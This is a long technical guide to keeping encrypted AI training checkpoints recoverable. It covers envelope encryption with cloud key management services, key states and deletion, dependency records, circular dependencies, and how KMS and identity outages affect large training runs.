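# Keeping encrypted model checkpoints recoverable when keys are lost, unavailable or deleted

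## How an encrypted checkpoint depends on a few keys

A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model. Developers save one every few hours during training so that they don't have to restart from the beginning after a crash, and they archive some of them afterwards. They encrypt checkpoints because anyone who copies one has a copy of the model. Encryption scrambles the files with a key, a short string of random bits. Nobody can read the files without the key, including a developer who has lost it.

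Large organizations usually manage such keys through a key management service (KMS), a network service that creates, uses, disables and destroys keys on request. Most KMSs use hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that hold keys and compute with them without revealing them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud both offer a KMS.

### What a checkpoint contains

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Running a finished model requires only the weights, but continuing to train it also requires the saved state of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. The widely used optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the corrections computed from each batch of data) and one of their squares. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software,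 treats this optimizer state as indispensable for a restart and attributes most of a checkpoint's size to it.

The size follows from simple addition. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights used in computation, 4 for a more precise 32-bit master copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages:

$$2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 \text{ bytes per parameter}$$

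A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs about 14 terabytes (TB) per checkpoint. The trillion-parameter model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) had a checkpoint of 13.8 TB.

Some training software leaves out the 16-bit weights because it can rebuild them from the master copy on loading, which reduces the total to 12 bytes per parameter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model saved this way took up 1,863.33 GiB (about 2.0 TB), within 0.04 GiB of the predicted size. The difference comes from the step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the configuration. A thief would need only the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model, compared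 with 12 TB for a checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter.

### How a job saves and loads an encrypted checkpoint

The data key encrypts the checkpoint files. It is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, and it is usually 256 bits (32 bytes) long. If the developer stored it in readable form beside the files, anyone who obtained both could decrypt the checkpoint. The standard solution is envelope encryption, in which the KMS encrypts the data key under another key, the key-encryption key (KEK), which normally never leaves the service. The developer can then safely store the encrypted data key, called the wrapped data key, next to the checkpoint.

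AWS recommends a sequence of steps in AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, the reference page for the request that starts the process. Applied to a checkpoint, a save runs like this:

1. The training job sends the KMS a request for a data key and names the KEK to use. The KMS generates a random data key and returns it twice, once in readable form and once wrapped.
2. The job encrypts the checkpoint files on its own machines with the readable copy, then erases that copy from memory.
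3. The job writes the encrypted files to storage, with the wrapped data key beside them.

A load, perhaps months later, reverses this:

1. The new job reads the wrapped data key from storage and sends it to the KMS.
2. The KMS unwraps it with the KEK and returns the readable data key.
3. The job decrypts the files, loads the model and erases the data key again.

Only the data key passes through the KMS, not the 14 TB it encrypts. In AWS's example, the wrapped data key is under 200 bytes. This makes the scheme fast and cheap, but recovery depends on two very small objects, the KEK and the wrapped data key. AWS has no spare copy of the wrapped key because, according to its *Generate data keys*, the service does not store or track data keys. If someone deletes the only copy, an intact KEK cannot recover the data.

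The KEK itself depends on other keys. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, a master key for each location encrypts the KEKs there, a key in an internal Google service encrypts the master key, and a root key protects that one. A KMS server has to fetch the master key before it can start. Customers control only the KEK and rely on Google to keep the layers above it running.

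AWS's virtual disks illustrate this dependence. Each encrypted disk has its own data key, and a wrapped copy of that key is stored with the disk. When a machine attaches the disk, the KMS unwraps the data key and the host keeps the readable copy in memory, so the disk does not need the KEK again until the next time it is attached. AWS warns that attaching a disk fails if the KEK is not enabled. A KEK that is disabled or scheduled for deletion can therefore go unnoticed until someone tries to load data that depends on it, which for an archived checkpoint may be a very long time.

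### Why more copies of the files do not help

Suppose a developer copies a 14 TB checkpoint to five sites. The copies protect well against fires, disk failures and careless deletion at any one site. But all five sites hold the same encrypted files and the same wrapped data key, which only one KEK can unwrap. If that KEK is gone, none of the copies can be decrypted. Trying out keys is hopeless, since a 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values.

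A small calculation shows how quickly the benefit of copying runs out. Let $p$ be the chance of losing the files at one site over some period, and $q$ the chance of losing the KEK. If all these losses are independent, then with $n$ sites

$$P(\text{checkpoint lost}) = q + (1-q)\,p^{n}$$

If $p$ = 1% and $q$ = 0.1%, figures chosen only for illustration, the risk is 0.11% with two sites and 0.10% with five. The three extra copies take up 42 TB but barely reduce the risk, because more storage cannot bring it below $q$.

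Giving each checkpoint its own data key does not protect against the loss of a key-encryption key (KEK) that wraps all the data keys. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 GPUs, records 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each in 55 days. A team that encrypted such a series with 523 data keys under a single KEK would lose every checkpoint if it lost that KEK. A second way to unwrap each data key, such as a second copy wrapped under an independent KEK, would keep the checkpoints recoverable. The extra copy adds a few hundred bytes per checkpoint, but it also gives a thief a second target.

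Providers work hard to reduce the part of $q$ that comes from faulty equipment. Google Cloud checks every hour that all stored key material still decrypts, takes hourly snapshots that it keeps for four days, and makes a full backup every day. These backups are for emergencies on Google's side. Customers can't rely on them to recover a key they have ordered destroyed, because Google also removes the key from its backups within 45 days. AWS deletes a customer's KEK only after someone schedules the deletion and the waiting period runs out. So a KEK in a provider's KMS is more likely to be lost because the service correctly carried out a mistaken or malicious instruction than because equipment failed.

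### Disabled keys and destroyed keys

A KEK is always in one of a few states, and recovery depends on which one. The definitions below follow Google Cloud's *Key version states*. AWS uses nearly the same definitions under slightly different names.

| State of the KEK | Can a job save or load with it? | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Yes | Not needed |
| Disabled | No | An administrator enables it again |
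| Awaiting destruction | No | An administrator cancels before the waiting period ends |
| Destroyed | No | None, except in some cases where the customer kept the original key bits |

The training job's requests fail in all of the last three rows. In AWS's table of key states, requests for a new data key and requests to unwrap an old one both fail as soon as the KEK is disabled or awaiting destruction. The rows differ in whether the key bits still exist. An administrator can re-enable a disabled key at any time. Destruction is final and can be stopped only during the waiting period, which is 30 days by default at both providers. AWS advises customers who are unsure whether they still need a KEK to disable it rather than destroy it. At Google, cancelling a scheduled destruction returns the key to the disabled state, so an administrator must still enable it before anyone can load a checkpoint.

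The exception in the last row covers imported key material, meaning key bits that customers generate themselves and load into the provider's KMS, and its limits depend on the provider. Google lets customers import the bits again after destruction. AWS customers can also reverse the deletion of the imported material alone, but they cannot reverse the deletion of the KEK itself. AWS ties everything a symmetric KEK encrypts to metadata unique to that KEK, so a new KEK with identical bits cannot decrypt it.

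### What each failure costs

If the KMS goes down, the network link to it breaks or someone disables a KEK by mistake, the key bits remain intact, and work stops only until the service or the key is back. Destroying a KEK or losing the wrapped data keys means losing the data itself, and waiting does not help. An attacker with enough access can cause either problem, by disabling keys to halt a run or destroying them to erase it. The attacker can also re-encrypt the victim's files under a key that the victim cannot use. The data is then lost unless the victim has another copy or obtains that key.

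Engineers measure such failures by recovery time and recovery point. Recovery time is how long it takes for work to resume. Recovery point is the moment the recovered state dates from, and the team has to repeat all work done after it. If the recovery time is short but the recovery point is distant, the team restarts quickly from an old state.

Lablup reports recovery points and recovery times for ordinary crashes in one training run. In the main phase of training, the job saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours. Across 23 abnormal terminations, the last checkpoint was on average 0.98 hours old. Loading the checkpoint and the training data then took 33 minutes on average. Full recovery takes longer, because someone or something also has to notice the crash and find working machines. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery.

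If those checkpoints were encrypted and a node crashed at the start of a four-hour KMS outage, the new job could not unwrap the data key until the service returned. The recovery time would be at least four and a half hours, but the recovery point would still be an hour before the crash. If someone had instead destroyed the KEK, the recovery point would move back to the newest checkpoint protected by another KEK or, if there were none, to the first step of training. Lablup's recorded runs total 1,294 hours, or 54 days, so losing a single KEK could mean losing training on that scale.

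Large training runs restart often. Han and colleagues cite a count of 419 unexpected interruptions during Meta's 54 days of training Llama 3, or roughly one every three hours. Not every restart has to read from remote storage. In the system that Han and colleagues built, a job recovers from a software crash with a copy in its own machine's memory, and from the failure of one machine with a copy in a neighbor's memory. It reads from remote storage only when a whole rack of machines fails. If a developer encrypts only the remote copies, most restarts will not involve the KMS, but the rare restart after a rack failure will depend on it entirely.

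### Recoverability against secrecy

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a tradeoff in storing keys. The most secure arrangement is to keep the key in a single well-guarded place, but one misfortune there can make the information inaccessible. Storing copies in several places avoids this single point of failure but increases the danger of a breach.

*On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes two extreme ways to store a key in $n$ safe deposit boxes. If each box holds a full copy, the owner can recover the key as long as one copy survives, but a thief only has to rob one box to get it. The owner can instead split the key into $n$ pieces, one per box, so that recovery requires all of them and any smaller number reveals nothing. A thief then has to rob every box, but the owner loses the key if even one box is destroyed.

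As an illustration, suppose each of three boxes has a 1% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of theft, all independent. If each box holds a full copy of the key, the chance of losing the key is one in a million and the chance of theft is about 3%. If the key is split into three pieces that are all needed, the chance of loss is about 3% and the chance of theft is one in a million. A quorum, in which any $k$ of $n$ pieces suffice, considerably reduces this tradeoff between loss and theft but does not eliminate it.

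Even specialists can make encrypted data too easy to lose. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of academic cryptographers, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, and the association had to annul the vote, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. For the rerun, it required only two of the three trustees. An association can repeat an election in a few weeks, but a developer that loses the keys to its checkpoints might have to repeat months of training.

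Losing every copy of the key is enough to make an encrypted checkpoint unrecoverable, whereas a thief needs both the key and the files to read it. If the files are hard to steal, this is a reason to keep somewhat more copies of the key than secrecy alone would suggest. The argument weakens with each additional site that stores the encrypted files, because a thief could take them from any of those sites and would then need only the key.

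## List everything needed to decrypt an old checkpoint

Loading an old checkpoint requires the files, the wrapped data key and the KEK. It also requires permission to use the KEK, an open account that contains it and software that can read the files. Any of these can disappear years before anyone tries to load the checkpoint, and the provider may not be able to help afterwards. AWS, for example, does not store what a KEK has encrypted, or how much, so customers have to work out its past use themselves. It is much easier to write a dependency record on the day of the save, which is a short file that lists everything a load requires, where each item is and who can replace it.

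### The dependency record

| Item | What to write down | Can the developer recreate it after a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint files | Every location, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file | Only by repeating the training |
| Wrapped data key | Its location and that of any second copy | No, unless another copy of the data key survives |
| KEK and version | The full identifier, the version in use that day, and who generated the key bits | Sometimes, if the developer generated and kept the bits; otherwise no |
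| Authenticated context | The exact text | Only if someone can reproduce it exactly |
| Key policy | Who may decrypt, and who may change the policy | Yes, while the KEK exists and someone can still edit its policy |
| Owning account | Account number, main login and who pays the bill | At AWS, the developer can reopen it for 90 days after closure |
| Identity system | Roles, second-factor devices and an emergency login | Usually, but it may take days |
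| HSM credentials | Who holds the smart cards and PINs, and where | No, if the lost cards held the only copy of a key |
| Decryption software | Program version, file format, cipher and settings | Yes, from the source code or a full description of the format |

The full identifier of the KEK matters because engineers often use an alias, a nickname that an administrator can point at a different KEK. In rotation, the periodic replacement of a key, either the KEK keeps its identifier and gets new key material while the KMS retains the old material for decryption, or an administrator creates a new KEK and moves the alias to it. If the alias has moved, using it to unwrap an old data key fails, and the team has to know which KEK it pointed to when the checkpoint was saved.

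Authenticated context is optional text, such as a run name and a step number, that a job sends with its request for a data key. The KMS binds the text to the wrapped data key, and unwrapping fails unless the caller supplies exactly the same text. The context isn't secret, so the simplest precaution is to store it in readable form beside the wrapped data key. A team that has lost the context can try to reconstruct it from the code that made the request, but unwrapping will fail if even one letter's capitalization differs.

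HSM credentials matter most to developers who run their own HSMs. Keyfactor, a security software company, documents an appliance that uses a backup key to encrypt all data leaving the HSM. The setup process writes this key to smart cards, so an HSM backup is useless without those cards and their PINs.

### Why a backup of the key bits may not be enough

A careful team might generate the KEK's bits itself, import them into the KMS and keep the original in a safe. On AWS, this backup works only while the KEK's own entry in the KMS survives, because of the binding to the KEK's metadata mentioned earlier. Schematically,

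$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_K(d;\ m, a)$$

where $c$ is the wrapped data key, $K$ the KEK's bits, $d$ the data key, $m$ the KEK's metadata and $a$ the authenticated context. Unwrapping $c$ requires the same $K$, $m$ and $a$. A new KEK with the old bits has the right $K$ but the wrong $m$.

According to AWS, even two ordinary KEKs that exist at the same time and contain the same imported key material cannot decrypt each other's data. AWS presents this as a security feature because it guarantees that only the KEK that encrypted the data can decrypt it. The team also cannot use its own software to decrypt the data without the KMS, because AWS does not publish the format of its symmetric ciphertexts and may change it without notice.

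If the original KEK's imported material has expired, or someone has deleted that material (which takes effect at once), importing the saved bits into the same KEK makes it usable again.

Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* explains that a customer who imported a key version and saved the key material can import the same material again after the version is destroyed. Destruction deletes the material but keeps the key's name and the version number. If Google generated the material, the customer has no copy to import and the loss is final.

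AWS customers who want a saved copy of the key to be enough for decryption can use an RSA key pair, in which a public key encrypts and a private key decrypts. AWS produces standard RSA ciphertexts, so the saved private key can unwrap the data key after being imported into a new KEK, or entirely outside AWS. Anyone who steals the private key can do the same without sending a request to the KMS. A training job that has downloaded the public key can also keep wrapping data keys, with no error or warning, after someone has deleted the private key. If no other copy of the private key exists, nobody can load those checkpoints.

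Keeping a second wrapped copy of each data key, as suggested earlier, would help here too. If customers want a third party to be able to decrypt data outside AWS KMS, AWS recommends encrypting it under a key independent of KMS.

### One missing piece can disable a whole KEK

In June 2025, AWS began letting customers rotate symmetric KEKs whose bits were imported, without changing the KEK's identifier (AWS, 2025). Such a KEK can have several sets of bits, which AWS calls key materials. All of them can decrypt, but only the current one encrypts. According to the AWS security blog, the KMS automatically selects the right material for each old ciphertext.

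The KEK as a whole has only one state, however. According to AWS's *Step 4*, part of its import instructions, all permanently associated materials have to be present before anyone can use the KEK. If one expires or someone deletes it, the state changes to "pending import" and every cryptographic request fails, including requests that need only the other materials. The customer has to import the missing bits again. (A new material that has not yet taken part in a rotation is exempt.)

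So if a team loses its last copy of the oldest material and AWS's copy expires, newer checkpoints become unreadable too, although the bits that wrapped their data keys are intact. If each of $j$ materials has an independent chance $r$ of permanent loss, the chance of losing the KEK is

$$1 - (1-r)^{j}$$

If $r$ is 1%, a value chosen for illustration, the risk is 1% for an unrotated KEK and 5.9% for one with six key materials. Google gives each key version its own state, so destroying one version affects only the data encrypted under it.

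Expiry makes this more likely. Customers can set an expiry date up to 365 days after an import and can change it only by importing the bits again, so an 18-month-old checkpoint under expiring material is readable only if someone has repeated the import. Turning expiry off removes the need for these repeat imports, but the customer still needs the original bits. AWS's *Protecting imported key material* warns that after certain region-wide failures, such as a total loss of power, AWS can restore the KEK and its metadata but cannot automatically restore imported bits. It advises customers to store the KEK's full identifier and the ID of each material next to the saved copy. Both belong in the dependency record, with a line for every material, not only the one in use when the checkpoint was saved.

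### Keys in the customer's own key manager

With an external key store, the cloud KMS sends its requests through a proxy server to a key manager that the customer runs elsewhere. The Swiss cloud provider Exoscale (2026) introduced one as a private preview in November. Its KMS and the customer's key manager each add a layer of encryption, so neither party can decrypt the data alone. This protects the customer from the provider, but the data can't be recovered if either key is lost.

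The dependency record must then cover the key manager, including its backups, HSM credentials, proxy settings and administrators. Someone could plausibly make an archive unrecoverable by retiring the key manager a few years later, when no current project uses it. Running systems may keep working at first, as with the encrypted disks described earlier, so the problem may go unnoticed. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* lists disconnecting the external key store and deleting the external key among the actions with this delayed effect.

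Keeping the external key does not protect a checkpoint if the cloud key is deleted. Deleting an AWS KEK in an external key store leaves the external key untouched, but AWS makes no exception for such KEKs when it says that deletion makes the data unrecoverable. At Google Cloud, the external key survives the destruction of the Google key version if the customer manages the external key manually. If Google coordinates it, Google destroys its own version first and then sends a destruction request to the customer's key manager. The record should state which arrangement applies, because with coordinated keys a single mistaken request can remove both.

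### Closing the account

A KEK can become unavailable without anyone requesting its deletion. When a customer closes an AWS account, the KEKs in it become inaccessible. According to AWS, requests from other accounts also fail, even if the closed account had given them permission. The checkpoint files may be in a different account that is still open, so someone who checks only the storage would not notice the problem.

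The customer can reopen the account within 90 days of closing it. After that, AWS closes it permanently, deletes the remaining content and never reuses the account number. A customer with unpaid bills has to settle them within 30 days of the closure, so the practical deadline can be much shorter. If the account belongs to an organization (a group of centrally managed accounts), the request has to come from the organization's management account.

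AWS does not require customers to delete the resources in an account before closing it, so an alarm that watches for key-deletion requests may never go off. An administrator tidying up old projects could close an account without knowing that it holds a KEK. Administrators can guard against this by searching the dependency records for the number of any account they plan to close.

### Circular dependencies

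A complete dependency record can still contain a circular dependency that makes recovery impossible. Suppose using the KEK requires an administrator's login, the login requires a code from a password vault, and the vault's disk is encrypted under the same KEK. This works while the vault is running. If the vault restarts while the administrator is logged out, the administrator can't use the KEK to unlock the vault's disk, because the login code has to come from the vault.

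*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes such a loop at Google in September 2012. After an email announced that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed, thousands of employees tried to use an internal password manager built for a small group of system administrators. The main server stopped responding, and so did the backup. The service had not had an outage in five years, and the engineer on call did not know how to restart it.

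When Google's password manager went down, engineers needed a smart card for an HSM to restart it. Engineers in Australia had cards in a safe, but they had stored the combination in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorized the combination of another safe and took out a card, but the restart failed with an error. The engineers in Australia then spent an hour drilling their safe open, and their cards produced the same error. The team needed another hour to discover that they were inserting the cards upside down. Google lost only time, since the cards and keys were intact. If the safe had held the only copy of a KEK and nobody had been able to force it open, the same circular dependency would have made the loss permanent.

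Large outages can expose many such loops at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Repairing a machine with an encrypted disk required its recovery key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organizations could not readily access those keys because of the outage.

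A team can look for loops on paper:

1. List what remains available when the KMS and every system that relies on it are switched off, such as people, printed instructions and a safe whose combination two people know.
2. Add any item from the dependency record whose own requirements are all on the list.
3. Repeat until the list stops growing.

If the readable data key is never added to the list, either the dependencies form a loop or the record is missing something. The record must also pass this test, so at least one copy should be readable without the KEK. The record contains no keys, but a thief could use it to learn where to look, so the team should restrict who can read it.

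The usual way to break a circular dependency is to move one item outside it. For a key service that runs inside the cluster it protects, dc-tec's *Failure Modes*, a guide to running the key service OpenBao, proposes separate management infrastructure. If an added system needs credentials too, the problem just moves there. Oracle A-Team, a group of Oracle engineers, therefore ends its chain of emergency systems with a file that holds the final credential, encrypted under a password. People have to remember that password or keep it on paper, so the team doesn't need another server to get it.

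### A checkpoint from 18 months ago

Suppose that on December 7, 2026, a team learns that an AWS account from a finished project will close in a week. The team wants to keep a 14 TB checkpoint from June 2025. The files are in another account, but the KEK is in the one about to close. The team generated the KEK's key material itself. It imported material A in June 2025 and rotated to material B in January 2026, each with a 365-day expiry, and it still has both in its own HSM.

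The tempting shortcut is to create a KEK in the surviving account, import A and B into it and let the old account close. The new KEK would even appear to work, because it could encrypt and decrypt new test files. But it could not unwrap the data key from June 2025, which AWS bound to the old KEK. The team has to use the old KEK while the account is still open:

1. It finds the KEK's full identifier in the dependency record and checks its state. Material A expired in June 2026, so the KEK is pending import, although B is valid until January. Nobody has noticed because the project ended in the spring.
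2. It looks up the ID of material A and imports those bits into the old KEK again, this time without an expiry date. Each import requires a fresh wrapping key and import token from AWS, so the ones from 2025 are no use.
3. It sends the wrapped data key to the KMS with the original authenticated context, the run name and step number. The KMS selects material A and returns the readable data key.
4. It decrypts the files with the archived software, compares their hashes with the record and loads the model.
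5. It wraps the data key under a KEK in an account that will stay open, stores the result beside the files and updates the record. The encrypted files do not change.
6. It blocks its own access to the old KEK and loads the checkpoint once more. If this works, the old account can close without taking the checkpoint with it.

If the team had found out only after the closure on December 14, it would first have had to reopen the account through AWS Support, settling any unpaid balance by January 13, 2027. Otherwise, AWS would close the account permanently on March 14, and the team would have no way to decrypt the checkpoint, even though it still had the encrypted files, the wrapped data key and both sets of key bits.

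## Keep a training run going while the key service is down

A KMS outage destroys nothing, and a run that is already training can often continue for hours without the service. The run needs the KMS only at certain moments, so the disruption depends on how many of them occur during the outage.

### When a run calls the KMS

A job on cloud machines usually calls the KMS on four occasions:

1. At the start, it unwraps the data key of the checkpoint it begins from. Its machines may also need the KMS to attach encrypted disks or read passwords.
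2. At each save, it requests a new data key, if it follows the sequence that AWS recommends.
3. When a machine fails, the replacement has to attach its own encrypted disk.
4. When the whole job restarts, its processes begin with empty memory, so it has to unwrap the data key of the last checkpoint again.

The training job doesn't use the KMS between these moments. If the job keeps its data key in memory, an outage does no harm until something clears that memory. The encrypted disks described earlier behave similarly, working without the KEK until a machine has to attach them again. According to AWS, detaching such a disk wipes the data key from the host's hardware.

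Large runs often have to restart, which clears their memory. Most of them are synchronous, meaning that all GPUs work in step. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, the failure of a single GPU may therefore require a restart of the entire job.

Each call to the KMS also depends on the provider's identity service. The job authenticates with a token that expires. If the identity service is down when the job needs a new token, the KMS will reject the job's requests even though the KMS is working.

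### What an outage costs

Suppose the job keeps its data key in memory and reuses it for every save, so that only a restart needs the KMS. Interruptions arrive at random, $r$ per hour on average, and the outage lasts $D$ hours. The chance that the run needs a restart during the outage is

$$1 - e^{-rD}$$

If the first interruption comes $t$ hours into the outage, the GPUs sit idle for the remaining $D - t$ hours. Averaging over all possible values of $t$ gives the expected idle time:

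$$\int_0^D (D-t)\,r e^{-rt}\,dt = D - \frac{1-e^{-rD}}{r}$$

Meta's figures for Llama 3 are from 2024 but are unusually detailed. The 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days mentioned earlier make $r$ about 0.32 per hour. Meta's report gives the cluster size as 16K GPUs, and Lablup gives it as up to 16,384. A three-hour outage would have a 62% chance of stopping the run and would idle the cluster for 1.08 hours on average, or 17,700 GPU-hours at 16,384 GPUs.

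*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Meta, gives more recent figures. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 40% fewer interruptions per GPU than in the Llama 3 run. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, but scaling up the smaller job's rate would give one every 50 minutes.

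The table applies the formula to a three-hour outage.

| Cluster and source of the failure rate | Chance of needing a restart | Expected idle GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs, 17 failures in 55 days (Lablup) | 4% | 29 |
| 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 rate | 62% | 17,700 |
| 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 68% | 39,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs, same rate per server | 97% | 219,000 |
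| 100,000 GPUs, Llama 3 rate per GPU | 99.7% | 249,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes | Over 99.9% | 270,000 |

At 100,000 GPUs, the disagreement about failure rates hardly matters, because some part will almost certainly fail early in the outage and the run will lose most of the three hours. On small clusters, the expected idle time is roughly $rD^2/2$. Since $r$ grows with the number of GPUs, doubling the cluster doubles both the idle time and the number of idle GPUs, which quadruples the loss. The loss also grows faster than the length of the outage. On the Llama 3 cluster, a one-hour outage would waste 2,400 GPU-hours and a six-hour outage 54,900.

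A team that applies the formula to its own cluster should count restarts, not faults. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures for ByteRobust, a ByteDance training system, which detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs but still spent 97% of the time on useful training. If every failure had stopped all the GPUs, the remaining 3% would have allowed about six seconds for each recovery, so most failures can't have caused full restarts.

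#### Failed saves can cost more than failed restarts

The calculation so far assumes that saves continue. A job that requests a new data key for every save can't save during the outage, and what happens next depends on how its software handles the error. For the Llama 3 cluster and a three-hour outage, the expected losses are:

- 17,700 GPU-hours if the job reuses a data key in memory and keeps saving.
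- 30,500 if saves fail but training continues. After a crash, the team also has to repeat everything the job computed since the outage began, so any crash costs the full three hours.
- Up to 49,000 if a failed save stops the job, because the run then stops at the first save whether or not any hardware fails.

On Lablup's smaller cluster, the same three designs would lose about 29, 57 and 1,500 GPU-hours. A team with a few hundred GPUs therefore gets most of the benefit just by changing its software to log a failed save, keep training and retry later.

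Planned interruptions are easy to reschedule. The Llama 3 run had 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes, in addition to 419 unexpected interruptions. Including the planned ones in $r$ raises the expected loss to 19,100 GPU-hours, so avoiding planned restarts while the KMS is down would save about 1,400 GPU-hours per three-hour outage.

#### Runs that recover without stopping

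Salpekar and colleagues built a system that avoids most full restarts. It divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 replicas, each holding the full model state. When a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline, and the others keep training. The repaired replica copies the current state from a healthy replica's memory. The system also writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, but reads one only when the whole system reboots.

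Such a run can recover from ordinary failures without a data key, but its replacement machines may still need the KMS to start up. Suppose the run has 15 replicas on 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs somewhere in the cluster every 18 minutes, and no replacement can start until the KMS returns. After three hours, only about half the replicas would still be training, and the run would have lost about 81,000 GPU-hours. That is much less than 270,000, but a pool of standby machines that have already started and attached their disks would avoid most of that loss. Salpekar and colleagues keep such a pool to shorten recovery.

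### Outages of key and identity services

Outages of a few hours happen, sometimes in the KMS alone. On January 7, 2026, customers of the French cloud provider OVHcloud could not reach its KMS in Sydney from 15:00 to 18:00 UTC. The company blamed an unexpected infrastructure failure, according to notices reposted in IsDown's *KMS incident notification* (2026). Google's notice *us multiregion* records 2 hours and 58 minutes of elevated errors in Cloud KMS on March 31, 2022. The errors affected a multi-region location, so spreading a key across several regions did not prevent them. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Key Vault, had trouble in its West Europe region on October 15, 2024. A notice reposted by the software company Graphisoft (2024) warned of possible problems with managing vaults and using their contents.

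In other incidents, the KMS failed along with many other services. On August 20, 2026, fiber maintenance reduced network capacity between Google's data centers in Oregon, and automatic rerouting failed to spread the traffic properly. Google Cloud (2026) lists both Cloud KMS and its identity service, Identity and Access Management (IAM), among the services with high latency or errors. The incident lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, and other regions kept working. Storage and virtual machines were also affected, so a job with its data keys in memory might still have been unable to save. The formula above treats training interruptions and KMS outages as independent, so it underestimates the losses when one fault causes both.

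One data center in Microsoft's West US region lost power on February 7, 2026. Azure's review (2026) lists Key Vault among the affected services, with intermittent failures to authenticate or retrieve secrets. The incident lasted more than 20 hours, but the review doesn't give a separate duration for Key Vault.

#### When the identity service fails

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with an error in the system that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* does not mention KMS, but it reports that identity services failed in the N. Virginia region. The service that issues temporary security tokens had errors for two 88-minute periods about seven hours apart, and many administrators could not sign in.

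Machines that were already running stayed healthy, but new ones failed to launch, or launched unreliably, for almost 11 hours. A run that lost a machine that night and had no standby would have had to wait for hardware long after the tokens were available again, so access to keys would not have been enough to restart it.

CipherStash's key service, ZeroKMS, ran partly on AWS. CipherStash's *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025) reports that ZeroKMS could not serve requests in that region for about two hours and then failed intermittently for several more. Using a different company's KMS therefore doesn't help if that company depends on the same cloud region.

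Google's outage of June 12, 2025 hit many regions together. According to a copy of Google's report on Ventrata's status page, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the system that checks quotas and policies. Google released the new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual rollout did not expose it. Policy data spreads around the world almost instantly, and the new code crashed because it lacked proper error handling. GitLab's *Incident Review* lists IAM and Cloud Storage among the affected services and mentions more than 40 others without naming them there, so it is unclear whether Cloud KMS failed. BTW Media's *one policy every region* notes that Google's existing infrastructure resources were not directly affected. As in the AWS case, running jobs were much safer than jobs that had to start.

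Keeping data keys in memory is of limited use during an identity outage, because writing to storage normally also requires a token. The job can reduce this risk by renewing tokens well before they expire.

### When thousands of machines restart together

When an outage ends, every stopped job tries to restart at once, which can overload other services. On February 3, 2026, as Microsoft was restoring access to files that new virtual machines need, work that had been blocked for hours resumed together and overloaded the service that issues identity tokens in the East US region. Automatic retries added traffic, and routing software sent retries to West US, overloading that region too. Enlarging the service twice didn't work, so engineers had to remove all traffic, repair the servers and let requests back in gradually. According to Azure, customers had trouble getting tokens for about six hours,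 mostly after engineers had fixed the original fault.

AWS had a similar collapse in October. After the database recovered, the system that manages physical servers had to reconnect to them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which took until 5:28 AM, three hours after the database recovered.

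A large training job can cause the same overload by itself. Providers limit how many requests per second a customer can send to the KMS, and the limit usually covers a whole account or project. Suppose 100,000 processes, one per GPU, all send the KMS a request to unwrap the data key at once. The KMS answers 1,000 requests per second in order of arrival, and each process times out after ten seconds and retries. In the first ten seconds, 10,000 processes get their answer. The other 90,000 send new requests, which join the queue behind their abandoned ones. The KMS then spends 80 to 90 seconds answering the abandoned requests while the queue keeps growing. Unless the processes retry less often, the rest may never get an answer.

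A provider that rejects excess requests immediately avoids this particular trap, but the job still has to wait. Three precautions help:

- One process unwraps the data key and passes it to the others over an encrypted connection within the cluster. That turns 100,000 requests into one. If each file has its own data key, the job has to send one request per file, which is a good reason to use a single data key per checkpoint.
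- After a failure, each process waits longer before every new attempt, with a random delay so that the attempts spread out.
- The team measures how many requests a full restart produces and arranges a sufficient limit in advance. During the AWS outage, customers could not open or update support cases for almost three hours, so that would have been a bad time to ask for a higher one.

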